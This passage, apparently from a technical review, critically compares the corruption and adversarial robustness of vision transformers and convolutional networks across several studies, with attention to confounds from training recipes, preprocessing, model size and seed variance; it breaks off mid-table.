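Differences in training data and augmentation also make it harder to compare architectures. The best-documented example is the dispute over whether vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the image, so each output depends on a small neighbourhood, while self-attention in a transformer lets every patch of the image draw information from every other patch. Three papers from 2021 and 2022 each reached a different conclusion, largely because they held different factors constant.

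### Early claims and their mismatches

According to Bai and colleagues, the claim that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks comes from two earlier papers. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) reported that transformers pre-trained on enough data were much more robust to unfamiliar images, including those with common corruptions. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Visual Transformers* (Shao and colleagues, 2021) reported that transformers were more robust to adversarial attacks. Bai and colleagues object that these comparisons used ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million weights, and ViT-B, a transformer with about 86 million. The models' training data, number of epochs and augmentation also differed.

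Their own results on ImageNet-C give an idea of how much size matters. They label the figures mCE, but these are almost certainly average corruption errors. Their conventionally trained ResNet-50 scores 57.9, which is close to the average errors of 58% to 61% in the earlier results for this architecture and far below its mCE of 76.7.

When all networks were trained with the same 300-epoch recipe, the average corruption error was 50.3% for ResNet-50, 42.8% for DeiT-S (a transformer with about 22 million weights) and 38.0% for DeiT-B, which is as large as ViT-B. DeiT-B's error was 12.3 points lower than ResNet-50's and DeiT-S's was 7.5 points lower, so about two fifths of DeiT-B's advantage comes from its size. Robustness also grew with size among the convolutional networks in this experiment. ResNet-200 had an error of 40.8%, nearly ten points below ResNet-50's. However, Wang and colleagues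 conclude in their survey of corruption robustness that robustness does not necessarily grow with model size.

### DeiT-S and ResNet-50 at equal size

For their main comparison, Bai and colleagues chose DeiT-S and ResNet-50 because they are similar in size, and trained each for 100 epochs. They trained ResNet-50 conventionally, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and a learning rate that dropped tenfold three times, without DeiT's strong augmentation. They trained DeiT-S with AdamW, a cosine learning-rate schedule, and RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix. Clean accuracy was almost equal, at 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S, but DeiT-S had a much lower average corruption error, 48.0% compared with 57.9%.

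They then changed ResNet-50's recipe to see whether it explained the gap.

| Network | Optimiser and learning rate | Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Average corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SGD, stepwise | None of the three | 76.9% | 57.9% |
| ResNet-50 | SGD, cosine | None of the three | 77.4% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-50 | AdamW, cosine | None of the three | 76.4% | 59.3% |
| ResNet-50 | SGD, cosine | RandAugment, CutMix | 76.7% | 56.3% |
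| ResNet-50 | SGD, cosine | Mixup, CutMix | 77.1% | 55.1% |
| ResNet-50 | SGD, cosine | All three | 76.4% | 54.0% |
| ResNet-50 | SGD, cosine | RandAugment, Mixup | 75.7% | 52.3% |
| ResNet-50 | AdamW, cosine | All three | 76.3% | 55.6% |
| DeiT-S | AdamW, cosine | All three | 76.8% | 48.0% |

On ImageNet-C, the best training recipe that Bai and colleagues found for ResNet-50 closes more than half of the gap with the transformer (5.6 of 9.9 points). Their conclusion that the recipe is not the key to the gap is therefore too strong. They credit the transformer's self-attention-like architecture, and the remaining 4.3 points are reasonable evidence for that, although they tried only a few combinations and might have missed a better recipe.

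The second argument uses distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. With DeiT-S as the teacher, a ResNet-50 student had an average corruption error of 54.2%, only 1.4 points better than without a teacher. With ResNet-50 as the teacher, a DeiT-S student still reached 49.3%. Both students were trained with DeiT's recipe, but each stayed close to the usual error for its own architecture, so the recipe does not easily explain the difference between them.

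They also attached the early layers of a ResNet-18 to a small transformer. This hybrid beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, and by 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet. Because a transformer block contains more than self-attention, we can't tell from this result which part of the block helped.

The results were different under attack. Against an attack that pastes small textured patches onto the picture, DeiT-S was 47.7% accurate and ResNet-50 was 19.7% accurate. Adding CutMix and RandAugment to ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy to 52.4%, so augmentation accounts for the whole gap. The splicing in CutMix resembles the attack. The best augmentation depended on the test, since this pair was the weakest of the four combinations on ImageNet-C.

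Against attacks that slightly alter every pixel, adversarially trained DeiT-S was 40.3% accurate, compared with 32.3% for ResNet-50. The gap disappeared when Bai and colleagues replaced ResNet-50's activation function, ReLU, with GELU, a smoother function that DeiT uses. They describe this as adopting the transformer's training recipe, but an activation function is usually counted as part of the architecture. On that view, the result shows that one small architectural change can matter as much as the choice between convolution and attention.

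### Redesigning the convolutional network

In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) did the opposite of the ResNet-50 experiments by fixing the recipe and changing the convolutional network. (From here on, "Wang" refers to this group, not to the survey's Wang.) Apart from a few larger models, they trained every network with DeiT's standard 300-epoch recipe, and they kept the computation per image close to DeiT-S's. ResNet-50 had an average corruption error of 51.2%, compared with 42.8% for DeiT-S.

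They started from four modified ResNets. All use depthwise convolution, which filters each feature map separately and so makes large filters affordable. Three also use an inverted block, which widens the features in the middle of the block, and these three differ in where the depthwise filter sits. Wang and colleagues then made three changes inspired by transformers:

1. Cut the picture into separate squares 16 pixels wide at the first layer, as DeiT does, instead of using overlapping filters.
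2. Enlarge the filters from 3×3 to 11×11, or to 7×7 in the inverted network with its filter in the middle, where larger filters could make training unstable.
3. Keep one activation layer and one normalisation layer in each block instead of three of each.

The table gives the average corruption error in per cent as the changes accumulate.

| Starting network | Before changes | 16-pixel patches | Larger filters added | Fewer layers added |
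|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depthwise | 50.1 | 44.3 | 42.5 | 42.3 |
| Inverted, filter in the middle | 47.7 | 42.5 | 41.1 | 42.1 |
| Inverted, filter earlier | 47.9 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 40.9 |
| Inverted, filter later | 49.0 | 43.8 | 43.7 | 41.6 |

All four finished below DeiT-S's 42.8%. Their clean accuracy was between 79.0% and 79.9%, compared with 79.8% for DeiT-S. The patches accounted for more than half of the improvement in every case. The effect of the other two changes depended on the block. Larger filters helped the first two networks but hardly affected the last two, and removing layers made the second network slightly worse.

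These results show that a network can be as robust as DeiT-S without self-attention. The usual objection to a shared recipe is also weaker here, because DeiT's developers designed this recipe for a transformer and the convolutional networks still caught up. Self-attention may still contribute to DeiT's own robustness. Testing that would require removing it from DeiT while keeping the patches and the rest of the design unchanged.

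The claim that convolutional networks can match DeiT-S is better supported than the claim that they surpass it on corruptions. Their leads range from 0.5 to 1.9 points, and differences of half a point mean little because reported results vary by about that much. Wang and colleagues give two errors for the inverted network with 16-pixel patches, 42.5% and 42.9%, and their ResNet-50 result is 0.9 points worse than Bai and colleagues' under nominally the same recipe. The lead is clearer on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the ImageNet categories. The redesigned networks were 45.9% to 48.7% accurate on it, compared with 41.9% for DeiT-S.

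The redesigned networks may also owe part of their small lead over DeiT-S to selection. Wang and colleagues tried several patch widths, filter sizes and layer positions, and chose among them using the benchmarks on which they report the final results. DeiT-S had no comparable search. Some of the choices had large effects. In the inverted network with the earlier filter, keeping the second activation layer gave an error of 47.3%, while keeping only the first gave 65.0%.

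Wang and colleagues repeated the distillation experiment with DeiT-S as the teacher. ResNets without the three changes had errors of 47.9% to 50.8%, while ResNets redesigned with them had errors of 41.0% to 42.4% and did about as well without a teacher. These results support Bai and colleagues' view that robustness depends on the architecture, but undermine their explanation that attention is responsible.

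For their larger redesigned networks, Wang and colleagues switched to a training recipe from ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network whose design borrows heavily from transformers. The networks' errors ranged from 35.1% to 38.8%, compared with 37.9% for DeiT-B. Wang and colleagues say they also tried DeiT's recipe and found no significant improvement, but they give no scores for it. Without those scores, readers cannot separate the effect of the new design from that of the new recipe.

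### Each family with its own recipe

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, argue against making the recipes as similar as possible, because this can harm one side. They tested published networks, each trained as its developers had chosen. The convolutional families were BiT, a set of enlarged ResNets, and ConvNeXt. The transformer families were the original ViT and Swin, which applies attention within small windows that shift from layer to layer. All had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection than the usual ImageNet, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet itself.

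Pinto and colleagues tested on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set. They did not use ImageNet-C, so the results concern other kinds of unfamiliar image. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 | 85.5 | 52.6 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 48.6 |
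| Swin-B | 87 | 84.7 | 49.7 | 59.6 | 74.7 | 45.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 78.0 | 24.2 | 43.2 | 66.3 | 18.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 196 | 86.3 | 58.2 | 64.6 | 76.8 | 50.1 |
| Swin-L | 195 | 85.8 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 76.7 | 48.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 | 84.4 | 47.1 | 61.5 | 74.3 | 46.0 |
| BiT-R152×4 | 936 | 78.2 | 30.8 | 47.6 | 67.1 | 35.1 |

Pinto and colleagues found "no clear winner". ConvNeXt was slightly more accurate than Swin at both sizes, except on ImageNet-A at the larger size. Their other tests give more support to the conclusion. ViT-L/16 was marginally the best at detecting images from unknown categories, and the network whose confidence best matched its accuracy varied by test set.

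Robustness differed far more within each family than between the best models of the two families. On ImageNet-A, Swin-B beat ViT-B/16 by more than 25 points, though both are transformers of almost the same size. ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, beat Swin-B by less than three. In these results, whether a model is a transformer or a convolutional network is therefore a poor predictor of its robustness.

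In a separate experiment, Pinto and colleagues tested the idea that self-attention leads a network to learn more reliable features. They fine-tuned networks to classify images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, either of which was enough to give the answer. Accuracy stayed between 95.7% and 100% when they randomised the photographs, but fell to about chance when they randomised the digits. Both transformers and convolutional networks had learned the simple digit and almost ignored the photograph.

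Pre-training had more effect than architecture on three of the four test sets. Pinto and colleagues also tested versions of ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B trained only on ImageNet, using the preprocessing recommended for each model in a widely used network library.

| Network | Pre-training on ImageNet-21k | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | No | 35.8% | 51.7% | 73.7% | 38.3% |
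| Swin-B | No | 34.4% | 47.2% | 72.1% | 32.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Yes | 52.6% | 62.5% | 75.4% | 48.6% |
| Swin-B | Yes | 49.9% | 59.8% | 75.1% | 45.4% |

On ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, pre-training adds 10 to 17 points to either network, while the networks never differ by more than six points. Comparing a pre-trained transformer with a convolutional network without pre-training would mostly measure the effect of the extra data.

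Test preprocessing can also change the outcome of a comparison. In their main results, Pinto and colleagues used the same preprocessing for every network: resize to 256 pixels, crop the central 224 and normalise. Switching to the library's recommended settings hardly changed the results for ConvNeXt, ViT or Swin, but it raised the accuracy of the largest BiT network, with the same weights, from 78.2% to 84.5% on clean images and from 30.8% to 58.5% on ImageNet-A. (For the smallest BiT network, the paper's text gives a rise on ImageNet-A from 10.97% to 38.98%, but the second figure is for ImageNet-R. The results table gives 26.89%.) Pinto and colleagues reject a shared training recipe because it can handicap one side, but their shared test pipeline badly handicapped one of the four model families they compared. They kept the shared pipeline because tuning the preprocessing for each network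 would risk fitting it to the test set.

### What shared and separate recipes measure

The experiments with ResNet-50 and DeiT-S show how the two designs are related. Let $E(A,T)$ be the average corruption error of architecture $A$ after training with recipe $T$. Write $R$ for ResNet-50 and $D$ for DeiT-S, with $T_R$ and $T_D$ for the recipes they started with. The gap under separate recipes splits into two parts:

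$$E(R,T_R)-E(D,T_D)=\big[E(R,T_D)-E(D,T_D)\big]+\big[E(R,T_R)-E(R,T_D)\big].$$

The first bracket compares the architectures under one shared recipe, and the second is the effect of changing ResNet-50's recipe. In Bai and colleagues' figures, the first is 7.6 points and the second is 2.3, for a total gap of 9.9. If ResNet-50 uses its best recipe instead of the conventional one, the second bracket becomes −3.3 and the gap falls to 4.3.

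DeiT-S therefore outperforms ResNet-50 by 4.3, 7.6 or 9.9 points, depending on ResNet-50's recipe. Only the 7.6-point gap was measured with both networks trained under the same recipe, but that recipe was designed for transformers. The 4.3-point gap is closer to what a user who tunes both networks would get, but it mixes the effects of architecture and recipe.

When Bai and colleagues used a shared recipe designed for ResNets to keep DeiT-S's adversarial training from collapsing, clean accuracy fell by 6.6 points to 59.9%. They also note that DeiT-S overfits without strong augmentation. If the same happens in ordinary training, using such a recipe for both networks would shrink the transformer's lead and could reverse it.

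Pinto and colleagues make a related objection to Bai and colleagues' main comparison. To match DeiT-S's training to ResNet-50's, Bai and colleagues cut it from 300 epochs to 100 and dropped three regularisation methods, namely random erasing (which blanks out part of a picture), stochastic depth (which skips layers at random) and repeated augmentation (which puts several altered copies of a picture into one batch). Pinto and colleagues say that this made DeiT underperform significantly, so the results are of limited use to someone choosing the best network.

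The objection is correct about the size of the recipe's effect. The full recipe raises DeiT-S's accuracy on clean images from 76.8% to 79.9% and lowers its average corruption error from 48.0% to 42.8%. But the reduced recipe put DeiT-S at a disadvantage, so it cannot explain why DeiT-S outperformed ResNet-50. When Bai and colleagues trained both architectures with the full recipe, DeiT-S led by 7.5 points.

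They considered that second comparison unfair to ResNet-50 because DeiT-S was also better on clean images. They then matched DeiT-S with ResNet-101, which has about twice as many weights and a clean accuracy of 80.2%. The transformer's lead on ImageNet-C fell to 3.0 points. Under the same recipe, the gap thus differed considerably depending on whether the models were matched by size or by clean accuracy.

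Giving each network its own strong recipe can also match their clean accuracy. Wightman and colleagues' best recipe takes an unmodified ResNet-50 to 80.4%, slightly above DeiT-S with its full recipe. Testing these two networks on ImageNet-C would compare them at similar size and clean accuracy, but none of the three comparisons includes that ResNet-50.

Pinto and colleagues also question whether the number of weights is a good measure of a model's size. Two versions of ViT-L each have about 305 million weights, but the one that cuts the picture into smaller patches needs four times as much computation. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by matching computation, though they don't match memory use or running speed.

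### Thousands of small networks with one protocol

A comparison of two or three networks cannot show how much robustness varies across designs. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) tested every distinct network in NAS-Bench-201, a collection built for research on automated network design. Each network repeats a small cell with six connections. Each connection can be a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, average pooling, a direct copy or nothing. These five options give $5^6=15{,}625$ combinations, but only 6,466 distinct networks.

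All the networks trained for 200 epochs with the same protocol. The only augmentations were random flips and crops, so no network gained an advantage by training on images like the test corruptions. Jung and colleagues measured accuracy on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C and under several attacks. For most corruption types, the gap between the average network and the best one widened as severity rose, which they take to suggest that architecture matters.

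To compare rankings, they used Kendall's rank correlation. It takes every pair among $n$ networks and checks whether two tests put the pair in the same order:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite order}}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Jung and colleagues describe the rankings on different corruptions at severity 3 as "mostly uncorrelated". A design that performs well on one corruption may therefore be mediocre on another, and comparing two designs by their averages over 15 corruption types can hide opposite strengths. Random variation between training runs also lowers the correlation, especially among networks with nearly equal accuracy.

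Clean accuracy can still help in choosing a network, despite the low correlations. When Jung and colleagues ran a local search guided only by clean accuracy, the networks it found averaged 56.9% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 58.6% for the best network in the collection. A search guided by robustness to a weak attack did no better, averaging 56.6%.

The way layers are connected can alone affect a network's robustness, too. Among 408 networks with the same number of weights, average accuracy under attack ranged from 21% to 40%, and most of the best ones placed one convolution after another. Jung and colleagues present this as a first observation, and it concerns attacks rather than corruptions.

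The collection contains no transformers, and its shared protocol probably suits some cells better than others. The protocol also doesn't make the scores comparable with results elsewhere. The networks from the local search have a clean error of about 5.4% and an average corruption error of 43%. Raj and Gandhi's conventionally trained ResNet-18 has nearly the same clean error, but its average corruption error is only about 25%. The gap may exist because these small networks are less robust, or because the two groups' pipelines differ.

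### CLIP with different image networks

Many users now start from large networks whose training they cannot repeat, so they can only compare the released versions. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that learn to match pictures with captions. Such a network can classify a picture without further training by picking the category name that fits it best.

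Their first comparison included OpenAI's CLIP, which used a transformer as its image network, and Google's ALIGN, which used a convolutional network. CLIP was more robust in all six application areas they tested. But CLIP trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, ALIGN trained on more than a billion noisier pairs, and the two models also differ in size, so the comparison does not show that the transformer made CLIP more robust.

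The second comparison is better controlled, because OpenAI trained several versions of CLIP on the same data with different image networks. Koddenbrock and colleagues tested them on corruptions that a language model had chosen from a fixed list to suit each area, such as rain for driving and clouds for satellite pictures. They divided each network's errors by those of the transformer ViT-L/14 and averaged the ratios over corruptions. They call this average mCE, although the standard mCE divides by AlexNet's errors and uses the ImageNet-C corruptions. Lower values are better. The number after the slash in a transformer's name is its patch width in pixels.

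| Image network | Driving | Food | Industrial parts | Medical | Faces | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 1.64 | 1.28 | 1.65 |
| ResNet-101 | 1.27 | 1.48 | 0.83 | 1.61 | 1.35 | 1.49 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.84 | 1.51 | 1.10 | 1.32 | 1.11 | 1.40 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.01 | 1.25 | 0.98 | 1.38 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| ViT-L/14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ViT-L/14, QuickGELU | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.84 |

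Koddenbrock and colleagues conclude that transformers are substantially more robust than ResNets. The average results support this, but the comparison does not control for model size, and ViT-L/14 is several times larger than either ResNet. ResNet-101 does better than the smaller ViT-B/32 on industrial parts and marginally better on food. The models also share training data but may not have used the same learning rate, batch size or amount of tuning.

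The ratios also partly reflect clean accuracy. On uncorrupted pictures of industrial parts, ResNet-101 has an accuracy of 77%, averaged over categories, and the baseline ViT-L/14 has 62%, so ResNet-101 starts with fewer errors.

The baseline is questionable. Koddenbrock and colleagues describe the last two rows as the same transformer with different activation functions, yet their accuracies on clean medical images are 85% and 97%. They do not say whether they trained two networks separately or ran one set of weights with both activation functions. If they used one set of weights, one row uses an activation function the network was not trained with, and the denominator for every score in the table may be too high.

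The two ViT-B networks are almost the same size and differ mainly in patch width, so they allow a rough check on Wang and colleagues' finding that larger patches improve robustness. The network with 32-pixel patches does better than the one with 16-pixel patches on driving, medical images and faces, and worse on the other three.

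## How to compare methods trained under different protocols

When two papers use different training protocols, the gap between their corruption scores can be too large or too small, or favour the wrong architecture. Raj and Gandhi's results on CIFAR-10-C are detailed enough to show how this happens.

### ResNet-18 and ResNet-56 with and without blur

Raj and Gandhi trained five architectures on CIFAR-10, both conventionally and with their falling blur schedule. The table gives the average corruption error for two of them (in per cent, means of three runs) and the differences.

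| | Conventional | Blur schedule | Effect of schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 25.03 | 18.78 | −6.25 |
| ResNet-56 | 28.67 | 20.37 | −8.30 |
| Effect of choosing ResNet-56 | +3.64 | +1.59 | −2.05 |

ResNet-18 has the lower error in both columns. (ResNet-56 has more layers, but its usual CIFAR-10 version is much narrower and has far fewer weights.) Now suppose that one paper reports ResNet-56 with the blur schedule and another reports ResNet-18 without it. A reader would compare 20.37% with 25.03% and conclude that ResNet-56 is more robust by 4.66 points. That lead is the sum of two effects with opposite signs:

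$$25.03-20.37=\underbrace{(25.03-28.67)}_{\text{architecture: }-3.64}+\underbrace{(28.67-20.37)}_{\text{schedule: }+8.30}.$$

In the opposite pairing, where only ResNet-18 is trained with the schedule, ResNet-18 correctly ranks first, but its lead is 9.89 points, compared with 3.64 or 1.59 when both networks are trained under the same protocol.

The number in the bottom right corner is the interaction, the difference between the schedule's effects on the two networks:

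$$(20.37-28.67)-(18.78-25.03)=-2.05.$$

Because the network and the protocol interact, a reader cannot correct a published score for its protocol by adding the same constant for every network.

The size of an interaction also depends on the measure. The schedule removes 25% of ResNet-18's errors and 29% of ResNet-56's, so part of the interaction arises because ResNet-56 had more errors to remove. With a 25% reduction, ResNet-56 would have reached an error rate of 21.5%. Its larger number of errors therefore leaves about 1.1 of the 2.05 points unexplained.

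Subtracting clean error changes the ranking. With the schedule, corruption adds 11.9 points to ResNet-18's clean error and only 10.0 to ResNet-56's. But this measure makes ResNet-56 look better than it should, because the schedule also raised its clean error from 6.6% to 10.4%. Researchers should therefore choose the measure before they see the results.

Here are all five architectures, with error in per cent and changes in percentage points.

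| Architecture | Conventional | Blur schedule | Reduction | Rise in clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 17.00 | 16.39 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-18 | 25.03 | 18.78 | 6.25 | 1.68 |
| ResNet-56 | 28.67 | 20.37 | 8.30 | 3.82 |
| All-convolutional | 31.19 | 27.83 | 3.36 | 0.64 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 33.03 | 29.60 | 3.43 | 2.24 |

The five networks rank in the same order under both protocols, but the gaps between them change a lot. ConvNeXt's lead over ResNet-18 shrinks from 8.0 points to 2.4. If only the weaker network of a pair were trained with the corruption schedule, it would overtake the stronger one in three of the ten pairs, all of them neighbours in the ranking.

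Raj and Gandhi conclude that the benefit is not specific to one architecture. Their results support this for the direction of the benefit, but its size depends on the architecture. ConvNeXt's error falls by only 0.61 points, which is less than 4% of its starting value, so a low starting error cannot explain the small gain. The gain is also about half the 1.20-point difference between the two results they report for ResNet-18 with the schedule, so the true gain for ConvNeXt could be zero.

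### The blur schedule with other augmentations

The schedule's effect varies just as much with the protocol's other augmentations. Raj and Gandhi combined the schedule with five of them on ResNet-18. The first row comes from their separate comparison of training strategies.

| Other augmentation | Without schedule | With schedule | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.60 | 17.58 | 7.02 |
| CutMix | 28.90 | 21.99 | 6.91 |
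| RandAugment | 18.77 | 14.59 | 4.18 |
| AutoAugment | 18.21 | 15.04 | 3.17 |
| Adversarial training | 16.29 | 15.82 | 0.47 |
| MixUp | 19.00 | 18.66 | 0.34 |

The schedule would add seven points on top of CutMix but almost nothing on top of MixUp, so two teams using these different protocols would correctly report very different gains.

Raj and Gandhi take these results as evidence that the schedule complements other augmentations. The schedule lowers the error in every row, but someone who already uses it needs to compare the entries in the "With schedule" column. MixUp lowers the error by 5.60 points without the schedule and raises it by 1.08 points with it. CutMix raises it in both cases. RandAugment, AutoAugment and adversarial training improve on the schedule alone.

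The interaction with MixUp is 6.68 points, more than the effect of MixUp itself. Perhaps both methods correct many of the same mistakes. The order of processing may also contribute. Raj and Gandhi blur each picture before they augment it, so MixUp can blend a blurred picture with a sharp one, and the fine detail of the sharp picture remains in the blend. Raj and Gandhi do not say whether they repeated these runs, so the 1.08-point rise could be chance, but an interaction of nearly seven points is unlikely to be chance.

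### Gaussian and impulse noise on different architectures

Wiemann and colleagues claim that the effect of each type of noise depends on the architecture. In their experiments with interleaved noise on ImageNet, ResNet-50 gained more from impulse noise and a vision transformer (ViT) gained more from Gaussian noise. The table gives average corruption errors in per cent and includes their convolutional Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100.

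| Network | Optimiser and length | No noise | Gaussian | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SGD, 50 epochs of fine-tuning | 89.1 | 88.2 | 87.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | AdamW, 30 epochs of fine-tuning | 69.5 | 66.1 | 67.7 |
| Wide ResNet | AdamW, 100 epochs from random weights | 52.6 | 47.5 | 49.3 |

The proposed explanation is that convolutional networks rely too much on small neighbourhoods of pixels, which impulse noise makes unreliable. Transformers rely more on global features, and Gaussian noise supposedly pushes them towards local detail. The support for this is a set of maps showing which image regions influence each network, for a few sample pictures.

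Impulse noise lowers the error by 1.8 points for both ResNet-50 and ViT, so the whole difference between them comes from Gaussian noise, which lowers it by 0.9 points for ResNet-50 and 3.4 for ViT. The pattern also holds when Wiemann and colleagues add the noise to Cutout, SAM, AugMix and VIPAug, a method that alters images in the frequency domain. But these are repeated tests of one convolutional network and one transformer, which also had different optimisers and lengths of fine-tuning. The published formula for the noise schedule gives eight noisy epochs for ResNet-50 and five for ViT.

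The Wide ResNet does not fit the architectural explanation, because it is convolutional but had lower corruption error with Gaussian noise under all five base methods. Like the ViT, it was trained with AdamW, so for these three networks the optimiser, rather than the architecture, predicts the better noise type. A possible reason is that the rule that rescales noisy updates is exact in plain gradient descent but only approximate in AdamW.

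The case for the optimiser as an explanation is not strong either. Impulse noise gave the Wide ResNet a slightly lower clean error every time, and without the noise corruptions the two types of noise perform about equally well. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 with AdamW for 30 epochs would help separate the explanations.

### A ResNet-50 with 89.1% corruption error

The ResNet-50 baseline is also a problem. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported an mCE of 76.7 for this architecture, equivalent to an average corruption error of about 61%. Wiemann and colleagues report 89.1 for their baseline and label it an error percentage, which makes it 28 points worse. On brightness, their network has an error of 79.1%, compared with 32.2% for ResNet-50 and 56.5% for AlexNet in the original benchmark.

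They may have divided by AlexNet's errors without saying so, which would narrow the gap but not close it. An mCE of 89.1 would still be worse than the 84.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich reported for the much smaller ResNet-18, and the brightness score would be 79 instead of 57.

The network itself seems sound, since its clean error of 25.8% is close to the original 23.9%. The cause could be the pipeline for corrupted test images, a different version of the corruption code, or fine-tuning that made the network more fragile.

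If the test pipeline is at fault, comparisons between noise types on ResNet-50 may still rank them correctly, because every run went through the same pipeline. The 19.6-point gap between ResNet-50 and the ViT could then come mostly from the fault affecting one model more than the other, much as Pinto and colleagues' shared preprocessing put BiT at a disadvantage. If fine-tuning damaged the network, the injected noise may partly be repairing that damage, in which case it would help an ordinary ResNet-50 less.

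Testing the publicly released ResNet-50 weights in the same pipeline would settle most of this. If they also scored about 89%, the problem would be in the pipeline.

### Eight seeds and one baseline

Even with identical protocols, two runs differ because the random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the images. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, report results for eight seeds on full ImageNet, which few papers on corruption robustness do. (From here on, "Yang" refers to this paper, not to the one about freezing shallow layers.)

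The S&D method acts on the filters in the first stage of a network. During the first few epochs, it compares each filter's output on clean and corrupted versions of the same images. It keeps the half of the filters whose outputs change least and replaces the rest with shuffled, flipped or transposed copies of the ones it kept. These filters then stay fixed while the rest of the network trains as usual.

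The eight ResNet-18s had accuracies of 34.2%, 35.1%, 34.9%, 35.3%, 35.4%, 35.0%, 35.8% and 37.6% on ImageNet-C, with a mean of 35.4%, a standard deviation of 1.0 points and a range of 3.4 points. Yang and colleagues describe the variance as minimal, but this is true only of clean accuracy, which ranges from 68.2% to 68.5% with a standard deviation of 0.14 points. Accuracy on corrupted images varies about seven times as much, so stable clean accuracy doesn't guarantee a stable corruption score.

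All eight runs beat the conventional network's 32.9%, by between 1.3 and 4.7 points. This is good evidence that S&D helps, but the baseline is a single figure. If conventional training varies as much as S&D does, the standard error of the average gain is

$$1.0\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac18}\approx1.06,$$

and the gain of 2.5 points is about 2.4 standard errors, right at the usual threshold for significance. Eight baseline runs would have made the case much firmer. The 37.6% run is responsible for much of the spread, as the other seven have a standard deviation of 0.5, but nothing except its high score is a reason to exclude it.

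Many claimed gains in this field are no larger than that spread. Raj and Gandhi's schedule beats constant blur by 0.44 points. Yang and colleagues chose their method of copying filters because it scored 35.6%, while two alternatives scored 35.5%. Across their experiments, the default settings score between 34.3% and 35.6%. Their lead over the best rival trained without strong augmentation is 1.3 points.

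A standard deviation of one point is only a guide for other networks and datasets. On CIFAR-10-C, Aizawa and Hayashi found standard deviations of 0.26 to 0.39 points. Wiemann and colleagues give a standard error of 0.4 points for their CIFAR-100 baseline over five seeds, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 points.

The spread determines how many runs a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% level, when single runs have a standard deviation $s$, each method needs roughly

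$$n\approx\frac{16\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. With $s=1$, that is 4 runs per method for a two-point difference, 16 for one point and 64 for half a point. An interaction involves four averages instead of two, which doubles the number of runs for each combination. Detecting the 2.05-point interaction between ResNet-18 and ResNet-56 would take about 8 runs per combination if $s$ were 1, but only 2 if it were 0.4. Raj and Gandhi averaged three runs and gave no standard deviations, so that interaction is plausible but not secure.

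### Results from other papers

Yang and colleagues compare S&D on a ResNet-50 with nine other methods. They disclose in an appendix that they retrained four of these, tested the released weights of a fifth, and copied the results of the other four from the original papers. The copied results include those of DAMP, the best rival without strong augmentation, which perturbs a network's weights at random during training. S&D's 1.3-point lead over DAMP is therefore a comparison between networks from two different laboratories, whose training recipes and test pipelines may differ.

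Yang and colleagues also copied a result for dynamic sparse training, which uses only some of a network's connections at a time and changes which ones are active during training. *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (2024), the source of the result, claims that this method can consistently make networks more robust to corruption than ordinary training. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, its accuracy is 38.7%, half a point below their baseline of 39.2%. If the original paper's gain is real, the method appears worse only because the two papers had different baselines.

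Copying a method's gain over its own paper's baseline would be better than copying its score, because subtracting the baseline removes any constant difference between laboratories. Interactions between the method and the rest of its training protocol would remain. For example, the blur schedule's gain of 7 points without MixUp would be a poor estimate of its gain with MixUp.

The comparison also includes a method called AdaSAP, with an accuracy of 43.3%, and a version of S&D, with 46.3%. Yang and colleagues mark both as having extra help, but AdaSAP had an improved training recipe and S&D had strong augmentation. S&D's 3.0-point lead could therefore come from the method, the recipe or the augmentation. Without strong augmentation, S&D reached 42.7%, 0.6 points less than AdaSAP.

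### One network's recipe is another's handicap

The same paper shows that a better training recipe can have uneven benefits. Yang and colleagues used both a 90-epoch recipe and a 600-epoch recipe with stronger augmentation, and the table gives the mean corruption error (mCE) for each. ResNeXt-50 is a ResNet whose filters work in separate groups.

| Network | 90 epochs | 90 epochs, S&D | 600 epochs | 600 epochs, S&D |
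|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 86.2 | 84.9 | 86.1 | 78.5 |
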